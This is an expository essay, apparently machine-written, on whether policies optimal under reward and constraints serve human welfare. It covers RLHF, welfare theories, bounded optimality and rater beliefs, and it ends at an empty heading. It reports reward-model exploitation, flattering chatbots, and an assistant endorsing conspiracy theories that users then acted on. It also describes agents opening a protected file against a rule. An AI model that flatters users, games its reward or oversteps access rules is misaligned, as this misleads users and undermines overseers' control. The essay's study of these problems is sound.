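# Whether a policy optimal under constraints is good for humans

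## Policies, rewards and constraints

A trained AI system follows a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Training pushes the policy towards a high score within limits set by money, time, computing power and the designers' rules. Even if training found the highest-scoring policy within those limits, that policy might be bad for the people it affects, depending on what the score measures and which alternatives the limits rule out.

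### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to gain a numerical reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 at every step when the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action if it involves chance. The thermostat might learn the policy "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise", but Lambert points out that this may not be the best policy, since the best one depends on how the room warms and cools.

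Most systems act over many steps, so one reward is not enough to rank policies. The return is the sum of the rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less. If chance affects the outcome, policies are ranked by their expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

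There is another way to write the expected return, and much of the theory rests on it. Take one state and one action, and add up how often the policy leads to that pair, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are. These totals, for all the pairs together, make up the policy's occupancy measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call them discounted visit counts and write the expected return of a policy π as

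J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, F(s, a) is the visit count under π, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose the thermostat's room starts at 65°F, comes into range after one step of heating and stays there, and γ is one half. Step by step, the return is 0 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which comes to 1. By visit counts, the cold room has a weight of 1 and the room in range has a weight of 1/2 + 1/4 + …, also 1, so the sum is 0 × 1 + 1 × 1. The answer is the same. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses relative frequencies, which add up to one; that changes the units and leaves the ranking of policies alone.

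The formula separates behaviour from scoring. The visit counts describe what the policy does, and the rewards are weights that somebody attached to that behaviour. Somebody else could attach different weights, so a policy is optimal only under a given set of them.

Training maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward. In the technical papers, the true reward is whatever the designer wants. Both differ from welfare, which is how well the lives of the people affected go, either person by person or combined by one of several rival rules. For example, a lender that wants only profit could write a proxy that tracks its profits exactly. The proxy would match the true reward, but maximising it could still harm borrowers, and the harm would come from what the lender wanted.

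### Rewards from human feedback

A chatbot's reward is harder to write down than a thermostat's, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people choosing which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. In the standard method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a reward model gives each response a score, and training fits the scores so that the gap between two of them predicts how often people prefer one to the other. In the usual formula, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Further training then moves the language model towards high-scoring responses. The prompt is the state, and the whole response is the action. Because the data contain only comparisons, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A high score is therefore evidence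 that people would choose this response over another, but it doesn't show whether either response does them any good.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that reward models make mistakes, and that a policy trained hard enough can end up exploiting them. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the average, weighted by the new policy's probabilities, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives two responses equal chances and the new policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If the two policies are identical, it is zero. Training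 maximises the expected score minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy.

### Feasible sets and optima

Many constraints have the same mathematical form as the return. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) assigns each state-action pair a cost as well as a reward, and sets a threshold for a policy's total cost. A policy under the threshold counts as safe, so "safe" here covers only what somebody chose to include in the cost.

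The feasible set contains the policies that satisfy all the constraints. The constrained optimum is the feasible policy with the highest proxy reward, and the unconstrained optimum is the policy with the highest proxy reward once the constraint in question is removed. The best feasible policy is the feasible policy with the highest welfare. These definitions don't guarantee that the best feasible policy is the constrained optimum.

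The policy that is optimal under constraints is also the best feasible one for people when the objective is their welfare. In *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026), a policy uses people's characteristics to decide who receives a treatment, and its welfare is the average outcome that results. Feasible policies stay within a budget per person and reach a minimum share of the population. The constrained optimum is then the best feasible policy by definition, provided that the outcome in the data captures how people fare. An analyst who records earnings but not health is using a proxy for welfare, even if the variable is called welfare.

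Adding a constraint can only remove policies from the feasible set, so it can never raise the highest proxy reward or the highest welfare available. But it can raise the welfare produced by the policy with the highest proxy reward, because it may remove a policy that scores well on the proxy and does harm.

All this assumes that training finds the optimal policy, which it may not. Skalse and colleagues (2022) called the results of deep reinforcement learning "often highly stochastic and suboptimal". The learned policy can get less proxy reward than the constrained optimum, and it may be better or worse for welfare.

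### Where constraints come from

Some constraints are practical limits, such as staff time. ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) reports that roughly 22% of the women drop out within the first three months. A call from a health worker can help keep a woman in the programme, but the workers have time for only a limited number of calls each week. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports a study in which staff called an average of 225 women a week, chosen by an algorithm. Here, a feasible policy is any rule for choosing whom to call that keeps the calls within the workers' available hours.

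The proxy reward here is how much women listen to the messages. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) notes that the scheduling programmes had until then optimised for listening, and that evaluations had always used it to measure success. Earlier research, including a randomised trial, found that such messages improve mothers' knowledge and the care of infants, so there is decent reason to think that listening helps. But the women whose listening would rise most after a call may not be the women whose health would gain most from one. With only 225 calls to give out, any difference between these groups affects who gets help.

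A system is also limited by its own knowledge, memory and speed. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian use the example of a personal computer that plays chess under tournament rules. A program could in principle find the perfect move by searching every line of play to the end, but it would run out of time long before it finished. They define a machine's feasible behaviours as those that some program on that machine can produce when they are needed, and they argue that perfect play is not among them. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results against human grandmasters. That program is the constrained optimum for the machine. Faster hardware would enlarge the feasible set without changing the reward, so a proxy that was harmless on a slow machine might become harmful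 on a faster one.

Designers add limits of their own, such as a safety threshold, a budget or a fairness rule, but these do not necessarily protect users. *Neural Optimization with Adaptive Heuristics for Intelligent Marketing System* (Wei, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes how LinkedIn decides which marketing emails to send to which members. The system maximises the predicted long-term value of the resulting sales, subject to caps on the expected number of people who unsubscribe and on the number of emails each member receives. It must also send a minimum number of emails for business products and a minimum number for consumer products. The caps give recipients some protection, but the minimums serve the company's plans and make the system send emails that it might otherwise have held back.

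It also matters whether the designer counts unsubscriptions in total or per email. In a randomised comparison with the older system, the new one raised predicted one-year value by 2.16% and sent 8.44% more emails. Total unsubscriptions rose by 1.52%, but unsubscriptions per email fell by about 6%. Wei and colleagues took the fall as a sign that the emails had become more relevant, which is plausible, but more people left the list than under the older system. Neither figure includes people who find the emails a nuisance but delete them instead of unsubscribing.

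### Five policies for a recommender

Recommender systems, which choose what each user of a service sees, fit this scheme well. In *ACT*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present ranking at YouTube as the problem of maximising a main measure while keeping secondary measures above set levels, or "guardrails". In one live experiment, they tested a version of the system that they knew would lower a secondary measure. The measure fell by 13.40% with a fixed, hand-set weight and by 2.25% with their automatic method. The guardrail mostly worked, but the method selects its weights using estimates from past data, so a policy that meets the limit according to those estimates can miss it slightly once it is running.

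In this invented example, a recommender has two equal-sized groups of users and can follow one of five policies. The example is small enough to show every option at once, which is never possible with a real recommender. Policy A is current practice. The units are arbitrary, and higher welfare is better.

| Policy | Proxy reward | Complaints | Welfare, group 1 | Welfare, group 2 | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
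| A (current practice) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 9 | 0 | −8 | −4 |

With no cap on complaints, a system that maximises proxy reward picks E, which scores 10. E has the lowest mean welfare of any policy in the table and leaves both groups worse off than they are under current practice.

Now suppose the designers allow at most 4 complaints. This rules out D and E, leaving A, B and C as the feasible set. The system picks C, the constrained optimum, which has a proxy reward of 7. The cap raises mean welfare from −4 to 3. The best feasible policy is B, which has a mean welfare of 5 and half as many complaints as C, but the system picks C over B solely because B's proxy reward is only 5.

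D has the highest mean welfare, 6, but the cap forbids it. C falls short of D by 3 points. The cap accounts for one of those points, because it excludes D and leaves B as the best permitted policy. The proxy reward accounts for the other two, because it ranks C above B. Better enforcement of the cap would recover none of the 3 points, since C already complies. A proxy that ranked the feasible policies by mean welfare would recover two of them, and recovering the last would require changing the cap or what it counts. Complaints are a rough measure of harm. D draws more of them than C, although group 2 does far better under D. That could happen if the people whom C harms do not notice the harm or have given up on complaining.

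C is harder to judge against current practice. It raises mean welfare from 2 to 3, but group 1 gains 6 points and group 2 loses 4. Anyone who calls the change an improvement assumes that gains to some people can make up for losses to others.

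## What it means for a policy to be good for the people it affects

Judging a policy like C, which helps one group of users and harms the other, requires deciding whose welfare counts, what welfare consists of, and how to weigh gains to some people against losses to others.

### Whose welfare

A policy can score highly on either the proxy reward or the true reward without being good for people, and a policy that is good for a system's users may be bad for others it affects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation between the AI system, the user, the developer and society. A system can favour one party at another's expense, for example by manipulating users to serve the developer's goals. The people who rate responses during training may also prefer responses that are bad for society.

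Research on flattering chatbots shows that different measures of whether a policy is good for people can conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not to. People who got the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

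If the proxy reward is the users' ratings, flattery raises it. Flattery also raises the true reward of a company that wants repeat visits, but not of one that wants to give sound advice. The user enjoys the conversation but may end up with a worse friendship, and the other person in the quarrel, who never used the system, may miss out on an apology. These harms are likely but not certain, because the experiment measured intentions and some participants may have been in the right. In a companion experiment, people read disputes in which a crowd had already judged one side to be at fault, and their willingness to make amends on that side's behalf fell by 28%.

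In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could disempower users, by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderate or severe had higher approval rates than the baseline. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher.

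Lenders, employers and colleges face a similar split, because applicants change their behaviour in response to how they are judged. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, measure welfare separately for the institution, the applicants and society. The institution's welfare is the accuracy of its decisions about who is qualified. Applicants' welfare falls when the scoring rule rates them below their real qualifications. Social welfare is the improvement in applicants' real qualifications after they respond to the rule. A college that underrated applicants to make them study harder might raise social welfare while treating the applicants unfairly. Xie and Zhang prove that all three measures are guaranteed to reach their best values together only under restrictive conditions, which are hard to meet when the scoring rule is complex.

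### What a person's welfare consists of

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division "now-standard" and argues for a broader classification, but the three families are enough to show the main disagreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled. Objective list theorists hold that welfare includes other things, such as knowledge or friendship, that have value beyond being pleasant or wanted.

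The three accounts disagree about a case that John Rawls made famous. A brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all else to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A desire theorist seems bound to accept that counting grass is the best life for her. A hedonist would need to know how much she enjoys it. An objective list theorist whose list includes achievement and friendship could say that her life is going badly even if she enjoys every minute.

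Robert Nozick's experience machine is a stronger objection to hedonism. A person who plugged into the machine for life would have whatever experiences she values most, such as that of writing a great novel, and would never know that they were unreal. If pleasant experience is all that matters, she should plug in. But she wants to write a novel, and the machine would give her only the experience of writing one.

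Economists came to favour desires largely because choices seem to reveal them, whereas pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people. Training on human preferences has the same practical appeal and the same difficulties. Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, with severe suffering if the craving goes unmet. Someone who simply counted fulfilled desires would have to recommend starting on it. A recommender system that created a habit and then fed it would also look good by this count. Desire theorists reply by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

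*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that people adapt their preferences to what is available, so someone with poor options may ask for little. It also points out that raters in RLHF mostly answer narrow questions, such as how well a response follows the instructions. High ratings on such questions are weak evidence that the response is good for the user overall.

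In about 50 cases in the Claude data, Sharma and colleagues found users who had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed, and who seemed to have acted on them. Most said they still believed the theories and did not express regret. The conversations therefore went well judged by what these users said, but badly judged by whether they ended up with true beliefs. A desire theorist who counts only informed desires would probably agree that they went badly, and a hedonist might too, since the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships.

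*Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that designers should not pick one theory, because the elements support one another. Virtues help people reach meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. This advice is sensible where the theories agree, as they often do, but it doesn't help much with flattery, which can be pleasant, wanted and misleading at once. Designers still have to decide how much each element counts. An objective list also doesn't give a system permission to overrule its users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold a demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose any interference with how they live.

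### Combining the welfare of different people

Suppose there is an agreed measure of each person's welfare. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, define the welfare of a policy as a weighted average of what it gives each person, with weights chosen by whoever is planning for society. Equal weights give the utilitarian rule, which ranks policies by total or mean welfare. They stress that choosing equal weights is already a value judgement. For example, a school might use a model to offer exam help to the students for whom it is most likely to work. By maximising the number of successes, the school treats every pass as equally valuable, although some students gain far more from passing than others.

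In the recommender example, the utilitarian rule ranks D first, then B, C, A and E. C ranks above A when both groups' welfare counts equally, but the two tie if group 2's welfare counts one and a half times as much as group 1's. With any heavier weight on group 2, A, the current practice, ranks above C.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. Suppose that every person's preferences, and those of the system acting for them, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which let a single number represent how much someone prefers each outcome. Suppose also that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. The theorem doesn't specify the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights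 by imagining a risk-neutral person with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society.

Someone very averse to risk would start from the same point but look mainly at the worst position they might end up in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also dispute the theorem's premises because they think rational people can have values they can't put on one scale. Even if the theorem applies, it combines preferences, and satisfying preferences amounts to welfare only if a desire theory of welfare is right. Systems trained on many people's conflicting preferences raise further problems.

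A maximin rule ranks policies by how the worst-off group fares. B and D then tie at 5, A scores 2, C scores −2 and E scores −8. Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are badly off but still count everyone else.

A policy can also raise the average outcome while harming most people. Cui and Han (2025), in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, consider a treatment that benefits a few people in a group enormously and harms the rest. If one person in ten gains 20 points and the other nine lose 1 each, the average gain is 1.1, so a utilitarian planner treats everyone. Cui and Han propose deciding by a chosen quantile of the individual gains instead. At the median, the group gets the treatment only if at least half of its members benefit, much like a majority vote. A lower quantile makes the planner more cautious. The median rule would reject the treatment in this example but allow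 one that harmed four people in ten.

Other rules set a floor that nobody may fall below, or give people rights that no benefit to others can override. A floor of zero excludes C and E. Xie and Zhang use a related "do no harm" measure, which averages people's losses and counts every gain as zero. When applied to welfare, this measure gives the move from A to C a score of −2, because group 2 loses 4 and group 1's gain of 6 counts as zero. Moving from A to B or D scores 0, the highest possible score.

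Economists often start from a weaker test, Pareto efficiency, which an arrangement passes if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. C passes because every other policy in the table gives group 1 less. C's efficiency is therefore no defence against the complaint that its burden falls on group 2.

### What the people affected could agree to

Contractualists ask which arrangement the affected people would accept under fair conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues use a version based on mutual benefit, in which people freely join an agreement because each expects to be better off with it than without it. T. M. Scanlon's rival version is based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

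To measure mutual benefit, Levine and colleagues suggest the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain over what they would have had without an agreement. If current practice is the fallback in the recommender example, B gives the two groups gains of 3 and 3, for a product of 9, and D gives them 5 and 3, for a product of 15. D therefore ranks first, or B if D is unavailable, and group 2 would refuse C.

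Multiplying the groups' gains works only for arrangements that leave no group below the fallback. E leaves the groups 2 and 10 points below it, and since two negatives multiply to a positive, its product would be 20, the highest of all. The choice of fallback also matters, because if current practice already treats one group unfairly, using it as the fallback lets the favoured group hold out for terms that preserve its advantage.

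Real negotiation among everyone affected takes a lot of time and resources, and working out what ideal negotiators would agree to can be just as hard. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that a system choose among easier approximations. It could consult people, simulate a negotiation between them, ask what would happen if everyone followed a given rule, or simply apply a rule that past agreements support. The system should choose the method with the highest expected Nash product after a deduction for the time and resources the method uses. It would then apply a rule in a familiar, low-stakes case and think longer about an unusual, high-stakes one.

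The researchers tested the idea by prompting four language models in different ways. In one type of case, an AI agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator who can't be reached. The test had 120 easy cases, where the usual rule gave the right answer, and 120 hard ones, where breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used little computation and did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost perfect on both but used the most computation. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and computation. However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on the contractualist ideal, so the test shows that models can imitate this kind of reasoning at different levels of effort, but not that the people in such cases would accept the results.

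Subtracting the cost of deliberation also creates a problem. Doubling everyone's gains on the welfare scale multiplies the Nash product by four for two people and by 1,024 for ten. This doesn't change which agreement is best, but it changes how much deliberation is justified. Someone has to decide how to weigh the operator's computing bill against other people's interests, and an operator who sets that weighting in its own favour will get quick decisions that are optimal by the formula but worse for the people affected.

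### Three benchmarks

Whether a policy is good also depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with current practice shows whether adopting it would improve matters. Comparing it with the best feasible policy shows how much more welfare is possible without relaxing any constraints. Economists call the best policy without those constraints the first best, and the difference in welfare between it and the best feasible policy is the welfare lost to the constraints.

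C raises mean welfare 1 point above current practice but falls short of B, the best feasible policy, and D, the best policy overall. The worst-off group scores −2 under C, 2 under current practice, and 5 under both B and D. Because B does as well as D for this group, the cap on complaints does not harm it, and the whole shortfall comes from choosing C. A company could therefore truthfully report that C improves average welfare, even though C harms the people who fare worst and a better policy was available under the same cap.

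### From a high score to high welfare

A policy with a high proxy reward is close to the best for people if three premises hold. For a chosen measure of welfare:

1. Across all feasible policies, proxy reward and welfare differ by at most ε, once they are on a common scale and a constant has been subtracted.
2. The learned policy is feasible, and its proxy reward is within δ of the constrained optimum's.
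3. The welfare of the best feasible policy is within κ of the welfare of the best policy of all.

The conclusion is that the learned policy's welfare falls short of the best policy's by at most κ + 2ε + δ.

To prove it, write R for proxy reward, W for welfare and c for the constant. Let L be the learned policy, F the best feasible policy and S the best of all. Then:

W(L) ≥ R(L) − c − ε, by premise 1

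R(L) − c − ε ≥ R(F) − δ − c − ε, by premise 2, since F cannot score above the constrained optimum

R(F) − δ − c − ε ≥ W(F) − δ − 2ε ≥ W(S) − κ − δ − 2ε, by premises 1 and 3

The error ε counts twice because the proxy can overrate the policy that training selects and underrate the one it should have selected. The constant doesn't matter because it doesn't affect how policies rank. Premise 1 covers every feasible policy, including untested ones, so a proxy that has tracked welfare closely so far can still have a large ε if it badly overrates a single untested policy.

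With a cap of 4 complaints, A's proxy reward exceeds its mean welfare by 1, B's by 0 and C's by 4. Subtracting a constant of 2 leaves errors of at most 2, so ε is 2. The cap excludes D, so κ is 1. The system finds the constrained optimum exactly, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 + 4 = 5, and the actual loss is 3, the gap between D and C. With no cap, κ is 0, but E's proxy reward exceeds its welfare by 14. The best constant is now 7, so ε is 7 and the bound is 14, while the actual loss is 10.

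The same calculation works for other caps:

| Cap on complaints | Policy chosen | κ | ε | Bound | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | E | 0 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| 6 | D | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | C | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Tightening a constraint can reduce ε by removing policies that the proxy scores wrongly, but it can also raise κ by removing good ones. At a cap of 1, only current practice remains, so the proxy's errors can no longer affect the choice, but no improvement is possible. A stricter constraint is not always safer. Tightening the cap from 6 to 4 lowers welfare by 3 points, and tightening it again to 2 raises welfare by 2 points.

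The premises guarantee a small loss, but the loss can also be small when they fail. At a cap of 6, the bound allows a loss of 4, yet the system picks D, the best policy, and loses nothing, because the proxy happens to rank D first despite its errors elsewhere. A designer who minimized the bound would choose a cap of 2 and miss D. Real designers would also have to estimate ε and κ from data on how people fare, which is much harder than reading them off a table.

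A small loss relative to the best policy can still leave people worse off than they are now. D's mean welfare is 6, so at a cap of 4 the bound guarantees only 6 − 5 = 1, which is less than the 2 that current practice provides. At a cap of 2, it guarantees 4, so the new policy is certain to be better on average than current practice. The guarantee covers only the chosen measure of welfare. If the measure is the welfare of the worst-off group and the cap is 4, κ falls to 0, but ε rises to 4.5 and the actual loss from choosing C is 7.

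## The best policy for a limited agent

A learned policy can fall short because the system lacks some ability, or because training made poor use of the abilities it has. Telling these apart requires knowing the best the system could have done. Rating the system by how closely it matches what a system with no limits would do can be misleading, because ideal behaviour often depends on abilities the real system lacks, and copying only the parts it can manage may be worse than doing something quite different.

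### Bounded optimality

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it knows. Most real machines, including chess computers, don't have time to find that action. AI researchers often settled for a weaker standard, which Russell and Subramanian call "calculative rationality". It requires only that a program eventually return the action that was best when it started. A chess program could meet that standard even if it took 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose its moves.

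In 1995, they proposed bounded optimality as a replacement. A program l running on machine M in a set of environments E has expected utility V(l, M, E), and it is bounded-optimal if no other program for M has a higher V in E. The best chess program for the eight-megabyte machine is bounded-optimal, with the utility function as the proxy reward and the machine as the constraint.

In a numerical example, an agent has three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers with expected quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Russell and Subramanian prove that if the agent knows its deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With 6 seconds available, that is the 5-second procedure, and running the 7-second one would score nothing. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the first 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in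 time in 30% of cases and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes in time in 50% of cases and is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it is the better choice even though its answers are worse.

For realistic machines, the best program is usually too hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property. A program has this property if, in sufficiently complex environments, it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any other program does on the original machine. They suspect, without proof, that programs designed to the calculative standard may be poor starting points for finding bounded-optimal ones.

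Bounded optimality is meant to ensure that none of the machine's capacity goes to waste. Russell and Subramanian also write that a proof of it yields "an agent whose actual behaviour is desirable". That holds only if the utility function, which they assume the designer supplies, measures what is desirable. One of their examples is a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters into bins. If its utility function counted letters per hour and ignored mistakes, its bounded-optimal program would sort very quickly and send letters to the wrong towns.

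### The theory of the second best

Economists had reached a related conclusion about markets. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an economy's best outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, satisfying the others is in general no longer the best course. A standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. Monopolies restrict output, which is normally a fault, but here the restriction also limits the pollution. If the government cannot curb the pollution directly, breaking up the monopoly could leave people worse off.

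The same thing can happen with a self-driving car. Let x be its braking skill and y its speed, and suppose that welfare is

W = −(x − y)² − (x − 10)²/10

The first term penalises a mismatch between speed and braking, and the second penalises poor braking in itself. Welfare is highest, at 0, when x and y are both 10. If the hardware caps braking skill at 4, the second term is −3.6 at any speed. The first term is zero only at a speed of 4, so the best available welfare is −3.6. A car that copied the ideal speed of 10 would get −36 − 3.6 = −39.6.

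Moving partway towards the ideal also lowers welfare, to −4.6 at a speed of 5 and −12.6 at a speed of 7. The car with a speed of 10 matches the ideal in one of two respects, but it does far worse than the car with a speed of 4, which matches it in neither. Choosing a better speed recovers 36 of the 39.6 points lost by copying the ideal, and recovering the other 3.6 requires better brakes.

This result depends on speed and braking affecting each other. If welfare were −(x − 10)² − (y − 10)², the best speed would be 10 for any level of braking skill, so a limited agent should copy the ideal speed. A designer therefore has to know which parts of the ideal behaviour rely on the missing ability.

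### What raters should assume about a system

People who rate a system's behaviour in RLHF can make the same mistake as the car that copies the ideal speed. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine a rater comparing two clips of a car driving to a destination, one on a short road along the edge of a cliff and the other on a longer road well away from it. A rater who assumes that the car will drive perfectly prefers the short road. If training then produces a car that can only roughly imitate what it saw, it may take the short road and drive off the cliff.

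In the standard model of preferences in RLHF, raters add up the rewards within each clip. In a later model, they judge each action by how good it would be if the agent behaved perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues propose that raters instead judge it by how they imagine this particular agent would act afterwards. In their simplest example, a safe action leads to a reward of 0, and a risky one leads to a choice between a move that wins 10 and a move that loses 10. An agent that makes the winning move 40% of the time can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 from the risky action, so a rater should prefer the safe one. If the agent makes the winning move more than half the time, the rater should prefer the risky action.

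Dandekar and colleagues define what raters ought to believe by considering every possible way of labelling a fixed set of pairs of clips. At least one labelling leads training to the policy with the highest expected return. An ideal belief is any belief about the agent that would make a rater label the pairs in that way. Raters should assume perfect behaviour if they can give unlimited preferences without error and the agent can learn any policy. Otherwise they may need to assume worse behaviour, and working out how much worse can require knowledge that nobody has before training.

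They also limit the damage a wrong belief can do in a simple case where the clips last one step, raters make no random errors and the trained policy follows every preference. If a rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by d, the policy loses at most d/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the discount factor. With d = 1, the maximum loss is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee is weak when distant rewards count for a lot.

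To test the idea in a less restricted setting, they simulated an agent on a 7-by-7 grid. Reaching the goal earned 200 points, stepping off one of two cliffs cost 200, and each other step cost 1. The agent took random actions at a fixed rate, which stood in for its limitations, and simulated raters compared its routes while assuming some rate of random action that could be wrong. These were the average returns after training:

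| Rate the raters assumed | Actual rate 0 | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result for three of the four agents. Raters who wrongly assumed a perfect agent taught the clumsier ones to walk near the cliffs, where they often fell off. But the loss from this mistake was fairly small, at 0.37 points for an actual rate of 0.3 and 1.09 points for 0.5. Underrating a perfect agent lowered the result by at least 4.43 points. At an actual rate of 0.1, raters who assumed perfection got better results than raters with accurate beliefs. The experiment therefore supports the claim that beliefs matter, but it only modestly supports the advice that they should match the agent's ability.

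The researchers also studied whether real people's preferences depend on what they believe about the agent. They recruited 259 people online and divided them into three groups. One group first watched a simulated car driving well, another watched it drifting across lanes and crashing, and the third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group, and the analysis used only answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

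People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drive more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we randomly picked one person from each group, the one who saw the crashes would be more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious, by about 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The study shows that a short video can shift preferences, but the researchers did not train a car on the answers, so it doesn't show that better-informed raters would have produced a safer car.

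Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about known limitations, such as an unusually wide turning circle, or collecting preferences in rounds and showing raters the latest version of the agent before each one. The second suggestion needs care because they define the ideal belief in terms of what the agent can become through training, and an early version may be much worse. Raters who judged by the early version would underrate the agent, which was the worse mistake on the grid.

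### Giving a limited agent a different reward

Designers can also allow for an agent's limits by changing its reward. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Jonathan Sorg studied this in 2010 as the optimal reward problem. They separate the designer's objective, which measures how well things turned out, from the reward that guides the agent. The optimal reward is the candidate that, when given to the agent, produces the history with the highest expected score on the designer's objective. The designer's own objective is normally among the candidates, so the optimal reward can't do worse than it. An agent that could perfectly optimise any reward would do no better by the designer's objective if given a different one, so any improvement comes from making up for the agent's limits.

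Suppose a delivery robot has enough battery for three moves and can plan only two moves ahead. The delivery address is three steps to its right and worth 10 to the designer. A coin lies one step to its left and is worth 1. If the robot's reward is the designer's objective, it goes left and ends up with 1, because the coin is within its planning range and the address is not. If the designer adds a one-off bonus of 2 for the first step to the right, the robot goes right. The address is then within its planning range, so it makes the delivery, and the designer gets 10.

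The bonus makes the proxy reward less accurate, because it gives points for a step that has no value in itself. In the terms of the three-premise argument, the designer's own objective has an ε of 0 but a δ of 9, since the robot gets 1 out of a possible 10. With the bonus, ε rises to 1 and δ falls to 0, so the bound on the loss falls from 9 to 2, and the actual loss falls from 9 to 0. A mismatch between the reward and the objective is therefore not a fault in itself. But the choice of bonus depends on the robot. A robot that could plan three moves ahead would have made the delivery without the bonus, so designers have to reconsider such a reward whenever they upgrade the robot.

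### Limits that bind the agent but not the person

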